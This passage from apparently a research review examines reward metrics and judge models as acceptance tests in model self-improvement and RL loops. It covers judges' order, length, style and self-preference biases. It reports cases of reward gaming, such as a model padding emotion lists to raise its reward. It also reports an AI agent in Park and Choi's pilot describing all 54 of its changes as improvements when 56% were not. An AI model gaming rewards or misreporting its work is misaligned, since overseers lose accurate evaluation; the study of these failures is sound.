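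The BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a phrase found in under 1% of the references. Training to match the references can't explain this, and Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen.

### ROUGE-L and BERTScore against a trained scorer

Li and colleagues also used GRPO, but started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, and PrefBERT, a scorer they built.

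PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters, takes the reference and the answer together and predicts how good the answer is. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 such pairs, each with a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1 as $(s-1)/4$. PrefBERT needs a reference, as ROUGE-L does and the general reward model does not, but it learns from ratings what counts as a good match.

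The training set had about 29,500 prompts from three sources. ELI5 contains explanations by Reddit users, Alpaca contains answers by an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs human-written documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to 3,346 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the authors rated the 3-billion-parameter models' answers to 150 of these prompts, with the model names hidden.

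| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| None (fine-tuning on the references) | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

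GPT-4 rated both models lower after training with either similarity score, ROUGE-L or BERTScore, and the smaller model's ratings fell much more. Human raters scored the larger model slightly higher after training with either one, but the differences are too small to mean much with 150 prompts. No humans rated the smaller model's answers, so the evidence for its large drops comes only from GPT-4.

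The model trained with the reward model got the highest rating from GPT-4 and the second lowest from people. Its answers averaged 710 words, and the human raters found them long-winded. By step 60 of training, each answer was already reaching the 1,024-token limit. Judge models tend to rate long answers higher, so GPT-4 rewarded the same long-windedness as the reward model did.

People rated PrefBERT highest among the trained models. Its published overall average of 3.36 can't be right, because its averages on the three datasets are all between 3.5 and 3.6. PrefBERT also had a larger share of answers rated 4 or 5 than the starting model, at 51% compared with 38%.

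The examples also give some reason for caution about PrefBERT. One prompt asked for a three-sentence answer about who a man was. The reference answer, written by a larger Qwen model, called him a film actor, while the PrefBERT-trained model said he founded a furniture company. Li and colleagues present the second answer as an improvement in following instructions. A rating that doesn't penalize such a contradiction offers little protection against fluent but invented answers.

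Training on ROUGE-L made answers more repetitive, with repeated word pairs rising from 4.7% of the starting model's text to 8.6%. Training on either ROUGE-L or BERTScore also led to generic answers. For example, when asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, the models only defined each one. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, since the reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore.

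The formula for the advantage makes this explanation doubtful. Suppose four answers have ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25. Their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, and would be the same if the gaps between the scores were ten times as large. The problem is probably that such small differences reflect wording rather than quality. A rise of 0.25 in BERTScore is also not small, since raw values differed by only about 0.1 between the best and worst systems in *What Comes Next?*.

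### Why the two studies differ

The two studies conflict less when compared on human ratings instead of judge models' ratings. In both, people rated the models trained on similarity scores about as highly as those trained on a reward model, or higher. The remaining conflict is that training on BLEU brought a large improvement in one study, while training on ROUGE-L and BERTScore brought none in the other.

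To test the effect of prompt difficulty, Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts picked in four ways. The untrained model's benchmark average was 34.3. It rose to 45.3 with the prompts that had the lowest initial BLEU scores, to 40.7 with random prompts and to 38.8 with medium-scoring ones, and fell slightly to 33.4 with the highest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues did not filter by difficulty, which could have reduced their gains. But random prompts still improved Chang and colleagues' model by about six points, so the lack of a filter alone does not explain why Li and colleagues saw no gain.

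The filter may also work differently with another starting model, though neither study tested this. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the base model was asked for headlines about bio-energy and wrote Python code about baskets of fruit. A low BLEU score may mainly identify prompts where a base model ignores the request like this. An instruction-tuned model seldom does so, so the filter would select fewer such prompts.

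The choice of score seems to matter less. Chang and colleagues didn't train on ROUGE-L alone, and Li and colleagues didn't train on BLEU, so nobody has compared the two on the same data. The closest evidence is from Chang and colleagues' runs on the 1,000 hardest prompts with five references each, where BLEU and BERTScore both reached 44.2 and a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached 41.6. ROUGE-L may therefore be a somewhat worse reward. But BERTScore worked as well as BLEU in these runs and brought no clear gain in Li and colleagues' study, so the difference between the studies must also have another cause.

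The choice of references had a large effect wherever Chang and colleagues varied it. On the same 1,000 prompts, the original Tulu 3 references led to a score of 45.3, those from Claude to 42.4, those from a small Llama model to 41.9 and those from Gemini to 34.6. The ability of the model that wrote the references clearly doesn't fully explain these differences. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512. At those lengths, even an answer that matched the reference perfectly until it was cut off would lose about a quarter of its BLEU score to the brevity penalty. This may explain Gemini's low score, though Chang and colleagues did not test it.

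Agreement with human preferences was also a weak predictor of training results. Across five sources of references, the correlation was 0.34, which Chang and colleagues call moderately strong, but five data points are too few to rule out no relationship. A developer who picks an acceptance test only by its agreement with people could therefore pick one that trains a worse model.

The most likely explanation is that the references were better than the starting model in one study and worse in the other. Fine-tuning on the references raised the score of Chang and colleagues' larger Qwen model from 34.3 to at least 40.0. In Li and colleagues' study, it lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 2.59 and the human rating from 3.21 to 1.93. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to ELI5, whose answers are casual and sometimes wrong. Consistent with that, the smaller model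 lost 0.95 points on ELI5 when trained on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.28 and 0.40 on the other two datasets. However, the larger model lost about 0.2 points on each dataset, which doesn't fit their explanation.

The evidence is indirect because neither study trained a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same references, which could settle the question. Every instruction-tuned model in Chang and colleagues' comparison scored higher than its BLEU-trained counterpart. Training that raises a base model's score from 34.3 to 44.6 might well lower the score of a model that starts at 51.2.

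Output length may account for some of GPT-4's ratings. Li and colleagues' starting model wrote 194 words per answer, which fell to 182 after training on ROUGE-L and 180 after BERTScore, close to the references' average of 185. A judge that favours length would rate the shorter answers slightly lower, but a difference of 12 to 14 words can hardly explain the whole fall in ratings. By contrast, in Chang and colleagues' study, training the larger Qwen model with the reward model led to shorter answers and higher scores than training it with BLEU. Chang and colleagues' 512-token limit in training may have prevented the runaway length that Li and colleagues saw. Both studies report lengths, but neither compares answers of equal length.

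### A reward that encouraged longer answers

Like recall-only ROUGE, any reference-based reward that doesn't penalise unmatched text can encourage padding. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of people in video clips without a fixed vocabulary. The reward used emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, to compare the list with human labels. It matched the meanings of single words instead of n-grams.

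The reward ignored synonyms, so they cost nothing, and every extra word was another chance to match a label. The model learned to produce long lists full of redundant words. Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a length penalty. If the model lists $n$ emotions and the clip has $m$ labels, the three versions they tried are, for $n > m$,

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}.$$

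A list keeps its full reward if it has no more words than the clip has labels. For a clip with three labels and a list of six words, the penalties multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. $P_3$ is usually the mildest, except when a clip has a single label. Then $\log m$ is zero, so adding a second word to the list reduces the reward to zero.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised the model's score on a separate test set from 62.5 to 68.4, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 62.8. The three penalties gave scores of 67.6, 67.8 and 68.1, and all of them stopped the overlong lists. The strictest, $P_1$, made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. When they repeated each run three times, the averages differed by about 0.3 points, little more than the variation between runs.

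The penalties thus seem to lower the score by less than one point, and the true loss in performance may be smaller still. Lian and colleagues measured performance with the same emotion-wheel metric that they used as the reward, so the 68.4 without a penalty includes any points gained from redundant words. A lower score with shorter lists therefore need not mean that the model recognised emotions less well.

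## Scoring a revision with a judge model

A judge model can give a high score to a good answer that shares few words with the reference. In the tablet example, it should accept "Have one tablet at breakfast and one at dinner", which gives the right advice, and reject the answer containing "without food", which reverses it. Word overlap led to the wrong decision on both. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives some support for using a judge. Adding factual errors to answers sharply lowered the scores from six judge models, while padding the answers made little difference.

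But a judge's score also depends on things unrelated to quality. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) traces the early evidence to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena comparisons in 2023. They reported that judge models favour answers because of their place in the prompt, their length, or their similarity to the judge's own outputs. Later researchers have measured each effect on newer models, and their results often conflict.

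### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt contains the user's request, the answer or answers to grade, and grading instructions. It may also contain a reference answer and a rubric, which lists criteria or describes what each score means. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of judge biases, includes a typical prompt for grading a single answer, in which the judge first points out problems and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. An answer with substantial factual errors gets 1 or 2, one of medium quality gets 5 or 6, and one similar in quality to the reference gets 7 or 8. The judge must put the rating in double square brackets so that a program can find it.

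A loop can have the judge grade the draft and the revision in separate calls, then compare the two grades. It can also use a pairwise prompt, where the judge sees both texts at once and names the better one. A pairwise prompt can reveal differences too small to change a grade, but it gives no absolute score to compare with an entry threshold, and the verdict may depend on which text comes first.

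Developers often ask for a score on each criterion as well as an overall one, but the criteria may explain less of the verdict than they seem to. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, used a regression to predict four older judges' overall scores from their criterion scores. They measured what the criteria left unexplained as $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation the regression explains. This tended to be much larger than the effect of reformatting the answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models rank answers to 100 medical questions with and without a list of five criteria. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs.

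*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judge models favour score options at particular positions in a rubric's list, and that these positions differ between models. For most models, averaging the scores over a few random orders of the options reduced the error.

A program then has to turn the judge's reply into a number, and this step can fail unnoticed. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop in which one model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Expert ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop kept the broken instructions. If the program had treated unreadable replies as missing,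 the loop would have had no improvement to accept.

Some developers read the model's probabilities instead of its text. If the judge assigns probability $p_k$ to each score $k$, the expected score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p_k,$$

which can distinguish a weak 7 from a strong one. In a pairwise comparison, the equivalent is the probability of the token that names each answer. Many commercial providers don't disclose these probabilities, though, so loops that use their models usually have to rely on the written rating.

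### Closeness to the reference and quality

A single judge prompt often mixes two different criteria, how close an answer is to the reference and how good it is. The prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* defines most of its scores by how well an answer meets the user's needs, but defines 7 and 8 by comparison with the reference. If the reference is poor, an equally poor answer qualifies for a 7 under one line of the rubric and a 3 under another. The prompt doesn't specify which line applies, so different judges may give the same answer different scores.

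Whether a judge grades quality or closeness to the reference matters most when the draft is already better than the reference, as model-written summaries often were in *References Matter*. In that case, a judge that grades closeness can favour a worse revision, as ROUGE-L can. Grading quality allows the judge to accept a revision that moves away from the reference, but only if it can tell good revisions from bad ones without relying on the reference.

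### Questions the judge cannot answer

Many judge models can't reliably pick the correct answer to hard questions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026. One of their benchmarks, JudgeBench, has 350 items from areas such as mathematics and coding, each labelled to show which of two answers is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose correctly 66.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 66.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. The judges' built-in reasoning was switched off, so some might do better in normal use.

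On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, all 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1%. After correction for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who checked Llama only against human preferences would not learn that it often accepts wrong answers.

A reference can help because the judge only has to check whether two answers agree, instead of solving the problem itself. Suppose a judge is right with probability $c$ on its own and always follows the reference when it has one. If the reference is correct with probability $r$, the judge is then also right with probability $r$, so the reference helps only if $r > c$. References that are correct 90% of the time would improve GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench and worsen Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Real judges sometimes overrule a reference, so this threshold is approximate.

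Wahi gives an example of the damage a wrong reference can do. In a loop that improved instructions for reviewing legal documents, a data error corrupted a correct label. The optimising model deleted valid compliance rules because deleting them made the instructions agree better with the wrong label.

### Order of presentation

Norman and colleagues showed judge models each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and counted how often the first answer won. Without any order effect, it would win half the time. The gap from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models generally had smaller gaps, but GPT-5.4's was 8.3 points and GPT-4o's only 4.5.

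Suppose a judge picks the second text regardless of content in 38% of cases, and in the rest picks the better text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, the second text then wins 69% of the time, a 19-point departure from 50%. If the loop always puts the revision second, it accepts 44% of the revisions that are worse than the draft, compared with 10% for a judge without the order effect. Judging both orders and requiring the revision to win twice would reduce this to 6%, but it would also reduce the share of better revisions accepted from 94% to 56%.

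The size of the effect depends on the task as well as the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders and counted the cases in which a judge did not choose the same summary both times, leaving out ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 of them, and whichever was shown first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. Yet in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a departure of only 4.1 points, so a low figure on a public benchmark does not guarantee a low figure on another task.

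Answer order also affects many judges more on hard questions. When Norman and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. A draft and its revision are often close in quality, and order matters most in such cases, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

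### Length

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) illustrates length bias with two answers about decimals. One correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The other claims, after a "detailed examination", that 0.11 is greater, and a biased judge prefers it because it is longer.

Current measurements of length bias range from almost nothing to a lot. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias has become a small problem under ordinary pairwise prompts. Values so close to zero are surprising because, in Chang and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena, always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65% of the time. A judge that agreed with people on such data would have to show some correlation with length, so Norman and colleagues' result may partly reflect the benchmark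 or the calculation.

Experiments that change only the length are easier to interpret. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and scored each judge's length bias, with zero meaning no preference. Two Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer version (0.24 to 0.44), Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer had instead been cut off, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the Claude and GPT-4o judges could distinguish useful length from padding, at least in clear cases.

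Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them. Among eight answers, one twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that advantage is probably deserved, since a longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor needs. In a self-improvement loop, though, a judge with this tendency will accept revisions that add words without adding content, and training on those revisions will teach the model to write longer answers.

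### Polished style

A judge may also reward an answer for looking careful or informative. In Wahi's experience with code, judges gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. Those faults are harder to notice than good layout because finding them takes reasoning.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measured a similar tendency in judges that compare two answers about an image. The answer that looked more informative was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original pairs and 50% on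 the rebalanced ones. The measured results are close to these scores, so most of the judges' apparent skill could have come from favoring the answer that looked more informative.

A model asked to improve an answer can easily add headings, examples and a more assured tone while leaving a false claim in place. These changes may lead the judge to accept the revision, and the claim then enters the training data in a more convincing form.

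### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or text like them, higher than their quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues made an influential early measurement of it in 2024, using summaries of news articles. They found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

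Measuring self-preference is difficult because a good model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer by model $j$, the self-preference of model $j$ is

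$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

A positive value means that a model ranks its own answer closer to first place than the other seven judges rank it. The rank and score differences in the table come from Ansari and colleagues, and the average ranks are calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Rank it gives its own answer | Rank from the other seven | Difference in rank | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
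|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer ahead of 99.4% of competitors. Its difference looks moderate, but it could hardly have exceeded 1 place because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0.

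The last column compares the score a model gives its own answers with the average score from the other judges. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher than they did. It probably marks every answer strictly. If Terra were the judge, its own drafts would therefore be at a disadvantage in a loop that compares scores with a fixed entry threshold, but at an advantage in one that ranks them against other models' answers.

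When a loop uses absolute scores, the judge's strictness can matter more than self-preference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents review 117 research papers that agents had written. Codex gave every author its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave every author its highest. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average. The agents showed little sign of favouring their own papers over others'.

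### Bias or correct judgement?

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference is an inability to judge hard questions. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that the judge would still vote for it. They then repeated the measurement with that answer replaced by another model's equally unsuccessful one. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the substitute, authorship couldn't explain its vote for its own answer.

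Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions an average vote of 62%. The average for other models' wrong answers was about 43%, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons using designs from four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The larger Qwen and Llama models tended to retain more.

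Panickssery and colleagues' result did not hold after the correction. In the repeat on one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote of 49%, but gave other models' inferior summaries about 67%. The test included only 59 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, but it is still a reason to doubt the original interpretation.

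But uncertainty can't easily explain Ansari and colleagues' results. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would place all of them, including its own, near the middle. Weak models would then seem to favour themselves, and the strongest would seem to underrate themselves. But Claude Opus 5, which had the best answers, favoured itself almost as much as the ranking allowed.

Chae and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect of writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored their own and one another's sets without knowing who chose them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. Adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges left an advantage of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores.

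These results are consistent if self-preference works mainly through style and shared ideas of what makes a good answer. The models in Chae and colleagues' experiment had no text of their own to judge, so they had little to favour. Ansari and colleagues' judges read full answers and favoured their own even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced this preference slightly, by 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues also cite research suggesting that judges prefer text with low perplexity, which means text that is predictable to the model, as its own writing usually is.

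Whether this is a bias depends on whether people share the judge's preferences. A model that favors thorough answers will write them and rank them highly, and physicians might agree with its rankings. Ansari and colleagues published before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

For a loop, Roytburg and colleagues' distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because the judge accepts wrong answers in both cases. Switching to a judge from another company may reduce a preference for familiar style, but it won't help with questions the new judge can't answer either.

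### Judges that favour their relatives

When a loop uses a judge model to score a model trained on the judge's outputs, the judge tends to favour that model. Researchers call this preference leakage, and Feuer and colleagues cite it among the known faults of judge models. It probably happens because the trained model picks up the judge's phrasing and habits, which the judge then scores highly. In a loop like Yuan and colleagues', where a model writes and grades its own training data, the writer and judge stay closely related in every round.

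Measurements on models from the same company give a rough idea of how strong such favouritism can be, although the models may be alike for other reasons. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family (their own and their sibling's) an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Combined with the 1.22 places for a model's own answer, this implies that judges raised their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.2. Replacing a judge with a sibling would therefore remove little of the effect.

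*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that judge text about images. Qwen-based judges showed a positive preference for a different Qwen-based model in nine of twelve possible pairings. The judges in the study also favoured their own outputs, with or without a reference.

### Why revisions are a hard case

A revision tends to have many of the features that mislead judges. It is usually longer than the draft, and repeated revision makes it longer still. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) had a model revise its own answers repeatedly without checking whether each revision was better. The answers grew wordier without steadily improving, and the ninth revision beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge decided which revisions to keep, the first accepted revision beat the original 94% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of improvement if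 the model making the comparison has the same biases as the judge that chose the revision.

Loops also often tell the judge which text is the revision, or who wrote it. In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, judges scored the same set of story elements with either the label "your own selection" or a label attributing it to another language model. The "your own selection" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points out of 7, whether or not it was true, and scores rose for all ten judges. A prompt that calls the revision "your improved answer" could therefore give it an advantage over an unlabelled draft.

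Labeling an answer as refined has a less predictable effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a marker about refinement lowered a judge's score by 0.57 points, though human raters saw no meaningful change in quality. The exact wording probably matters. A developer can avoid the problem by omitting all labels and presenting the two texts in random order.

Self-preference may do less harm than expected when one model writes both the draft and the revision. The judge should favour both texts to a similar degree, so most of the advantage cancels out in the comparison. The bias returns when a person or a different model wrote the draft and the judge's own model revised it. It can also return if revision brings the text closer to the model's usual style.

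Park and Choi's experiment shows that these comparisons can go badly wrong when the text doesn't show whether a change worked. An AI agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users, whose responses the agent could not see directly, determined whether each change helped. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% brought no gain or made things worse. A strong judge read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the text did show whether a change had worked, the judge accepted no false improvements. This was a small pilot with one agent, but the contrast suggests that a better judge won't help much if the text doesn't contain the information it needs.

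### Ties, coarse scores and repeated calls

Many revisions are neither better nor worse than the draft, and judges seem to handle such ties poorly. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 84.9% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.511. The corrected measure, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with $p_e = 1/3$, agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people rated as ties, which the first figure leaves out and the second seems to include.

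Scoring answers individually produces another kind of tie, because judges use so little of the scale. Two of Chae and colleagues' ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores of a seven-point scale. If such a judge scored a draft and a revision independently, the scores would be equal at least a third of the time. A loop that requires the revision to score higher would reject it in all of these cases, including those where it is slightly better.

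Because a judge's scores vary between calls, a loop can accept a revision that is no better than the original. Suppose the judge gives each text a 7 in 60% of calls and an 8 in the other 40%, an expected score of 7.4 for both. With one call for each text, the revision scores higher 24% of the time, and the loop accepts it. Averaging several calls reduces the problem slowly. If the expected scores were 7.4 and 7.6, the loop would need about 48 calls for each text to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.1, half the gap between them.

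How much a judge's replies vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In their own tests at temperature 0, reliability across repeated calls (where 1 means perfect agreement) averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

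A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. Of the 16 judges tested for reliability on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest order effect, meaning that the order of the answers influenced its verdicts. Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order would have produced the same mistakes almost every time.

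## The same training loop run with ROUGE-L and with a judge model

The cleanest way to measure how much an acceptance test matters is to run the same loop twice and change only the test, since separate studies usually also differ in their models, prompts and references. Ramji and colleagues did this with STaPLe, comparing a judge model with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words an answer shares with the reference. After three rounds the two versions performed almost equally well. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran a similar comparison with a different training method and found a large advantage for the judge.

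### The loop in detail

Ramji and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew prompts in equal parts from four public datasets covering helpful and harmless conversation, general instructions, summaries of Reddit posts and questions about Wikipedia articles. The first round used 50,000 prompts, and each later round used 10,000 new ones. Where a dataset recorded which of two answers people preferred, they used the preferred answer as the reference.

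When ROUGE-L is the test, the loop revises any draft that scores an $F_1$ below 0.4 against the reference. The model proposes 16 principles, such as "Conciseness and Clarity", and writes a separate critique and revision for each. The loop keeps the highest-scoring revision if it beats the draft by any amount.

The model learns to produce the principle and the revision from the prompt and the draft. The developers leave the critiques out of the training set. They also leave out drafts that reach the threshold, so the model trains only on examples that include a revision.

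With $N$ principles, a prompt that needs revision takes $3N+1$ model calls: one for the draft, then $N$ each for principles, critiques and revisions. At $N = 16$ that is 49 calls. Using a judge to score the draft and all 16 revisions adds 17 calls, bringing the total to $4N+2 = 66$. If every draft in the first round fell below the threshold, the round would require 850,000 judge calls.

The mathematical derivation of STaPLe gives larger improvements more weight. In it, the chance of accepting a revision is proportional to

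$$\max\big(0,\; f(y^2, y^G) - f(y^1, y^G)\big).$$

The algorithm that Ramji and colleagues list drops this weighting and treats every improvement alike. With ROUGE-L, a trivial edit can count as an improvement. A 100-word draft that shares 30 words in the same order with a 100-word reference scores $60/200 = 0.300$, and deleting one unmatched word raises the score to $60/199 = 0.302$.

When the dataset has several good answers to a prompt, STaPLe averages the draft's similarity to them, whereas Lin's ROUGE takes the highest. Averaging penalises a draft that closely matches one answer but not the others. For example, a draft with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 averages 0.33, so it goes back for revision.

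### What the judge scored

In the second version, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 replaces ROUGE-L in every decision. It rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the loop revises any draft rated below 9.

Ramji and colleagues adapted the judge's prompt from a benchmark for conversations based on documents. Phi-4 receives the user's request, the reference and the answer, and assesses the answer's faithfulness, appropriateness and completeness. According to the prompt, a complete answer contains the information in the reference, and an appropriate one deals with the whole question without adding anything else. The prompt doesn't define faithfulness, and it still mentions a "provided document" although the loop supplies none. The output format also puts the score before the justification, so Phi-4 may settle on a score before giving its reasons.

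Phi-4 therefore mainly measured how closely an answer's content matched the reference, while ROUGE-L measured how closely its wording did. The experiment compares two kinds of similarity, so it provides little evidence about a judge that grades quality without regard to the reference.

The two tests can still give different results on individual answers. If the reference is just "Paris", the correct draft "The capital of France is Paris" has a ROUGE-L of $2/7 \approx 0.29$, so the loop sends it back for revision. The loop will then accept "It is Paris" as an improvement because that scores 0.5. With Phi-4 as the judge, the original draft would probably score 9 or 10 and not be sent back.

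A zero improvement margin also means something different on the judge's scale. If Phi-4 gives whole-number ratings, a revision has to score at least one point higher out of ten, whereas on ROUGE-L a thousandth is enough. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges' ratings of single answers bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. Those judges lacked the reference that Phi-4 had, so Phi-4 may have distinguished between answers better. But when several revisions share its top rating, the choice between them is arbitrary.

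### Three rounds with each test

Ramji and colleagues ran this comparison with a variant of STaPLe that groups similar principles and replaces each principle with a typical member of its group. They measured the results on three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 805 prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. For MT-Bench, GPT-4o graded 80 two-turn conversations out of 10. For the 541 prompts of IFEval, the judge model Prometheus chose whether the trained model's answer or the original model's better reflected the principle in use.

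| Model and test | AlpacaEval, rounds 1, 2, 3 | MT-Bench, round 3 | IFEval win rate, round 3 | Accepted examples in thousands, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ROUGE-L | 31.9, 34.6, 35.7 | 7.72 | 68.4% | 28.2, 6.0, 6.2 |
| Llama, judge | 31.6, 34.1, 35.6 | 7.70 | 68.0% | 25.8, 5.7, 6.3 |
| Granite, ROUGE-L | 36.2, 38.7, 39.4 | 8.06 | 69.9% | 24.1, 5.1, 5.4 |
| Granite, judge | 36.0, 39.0, 40.4 | 8.07 | 70.2% | 20.9, 5.2, 6.3 |
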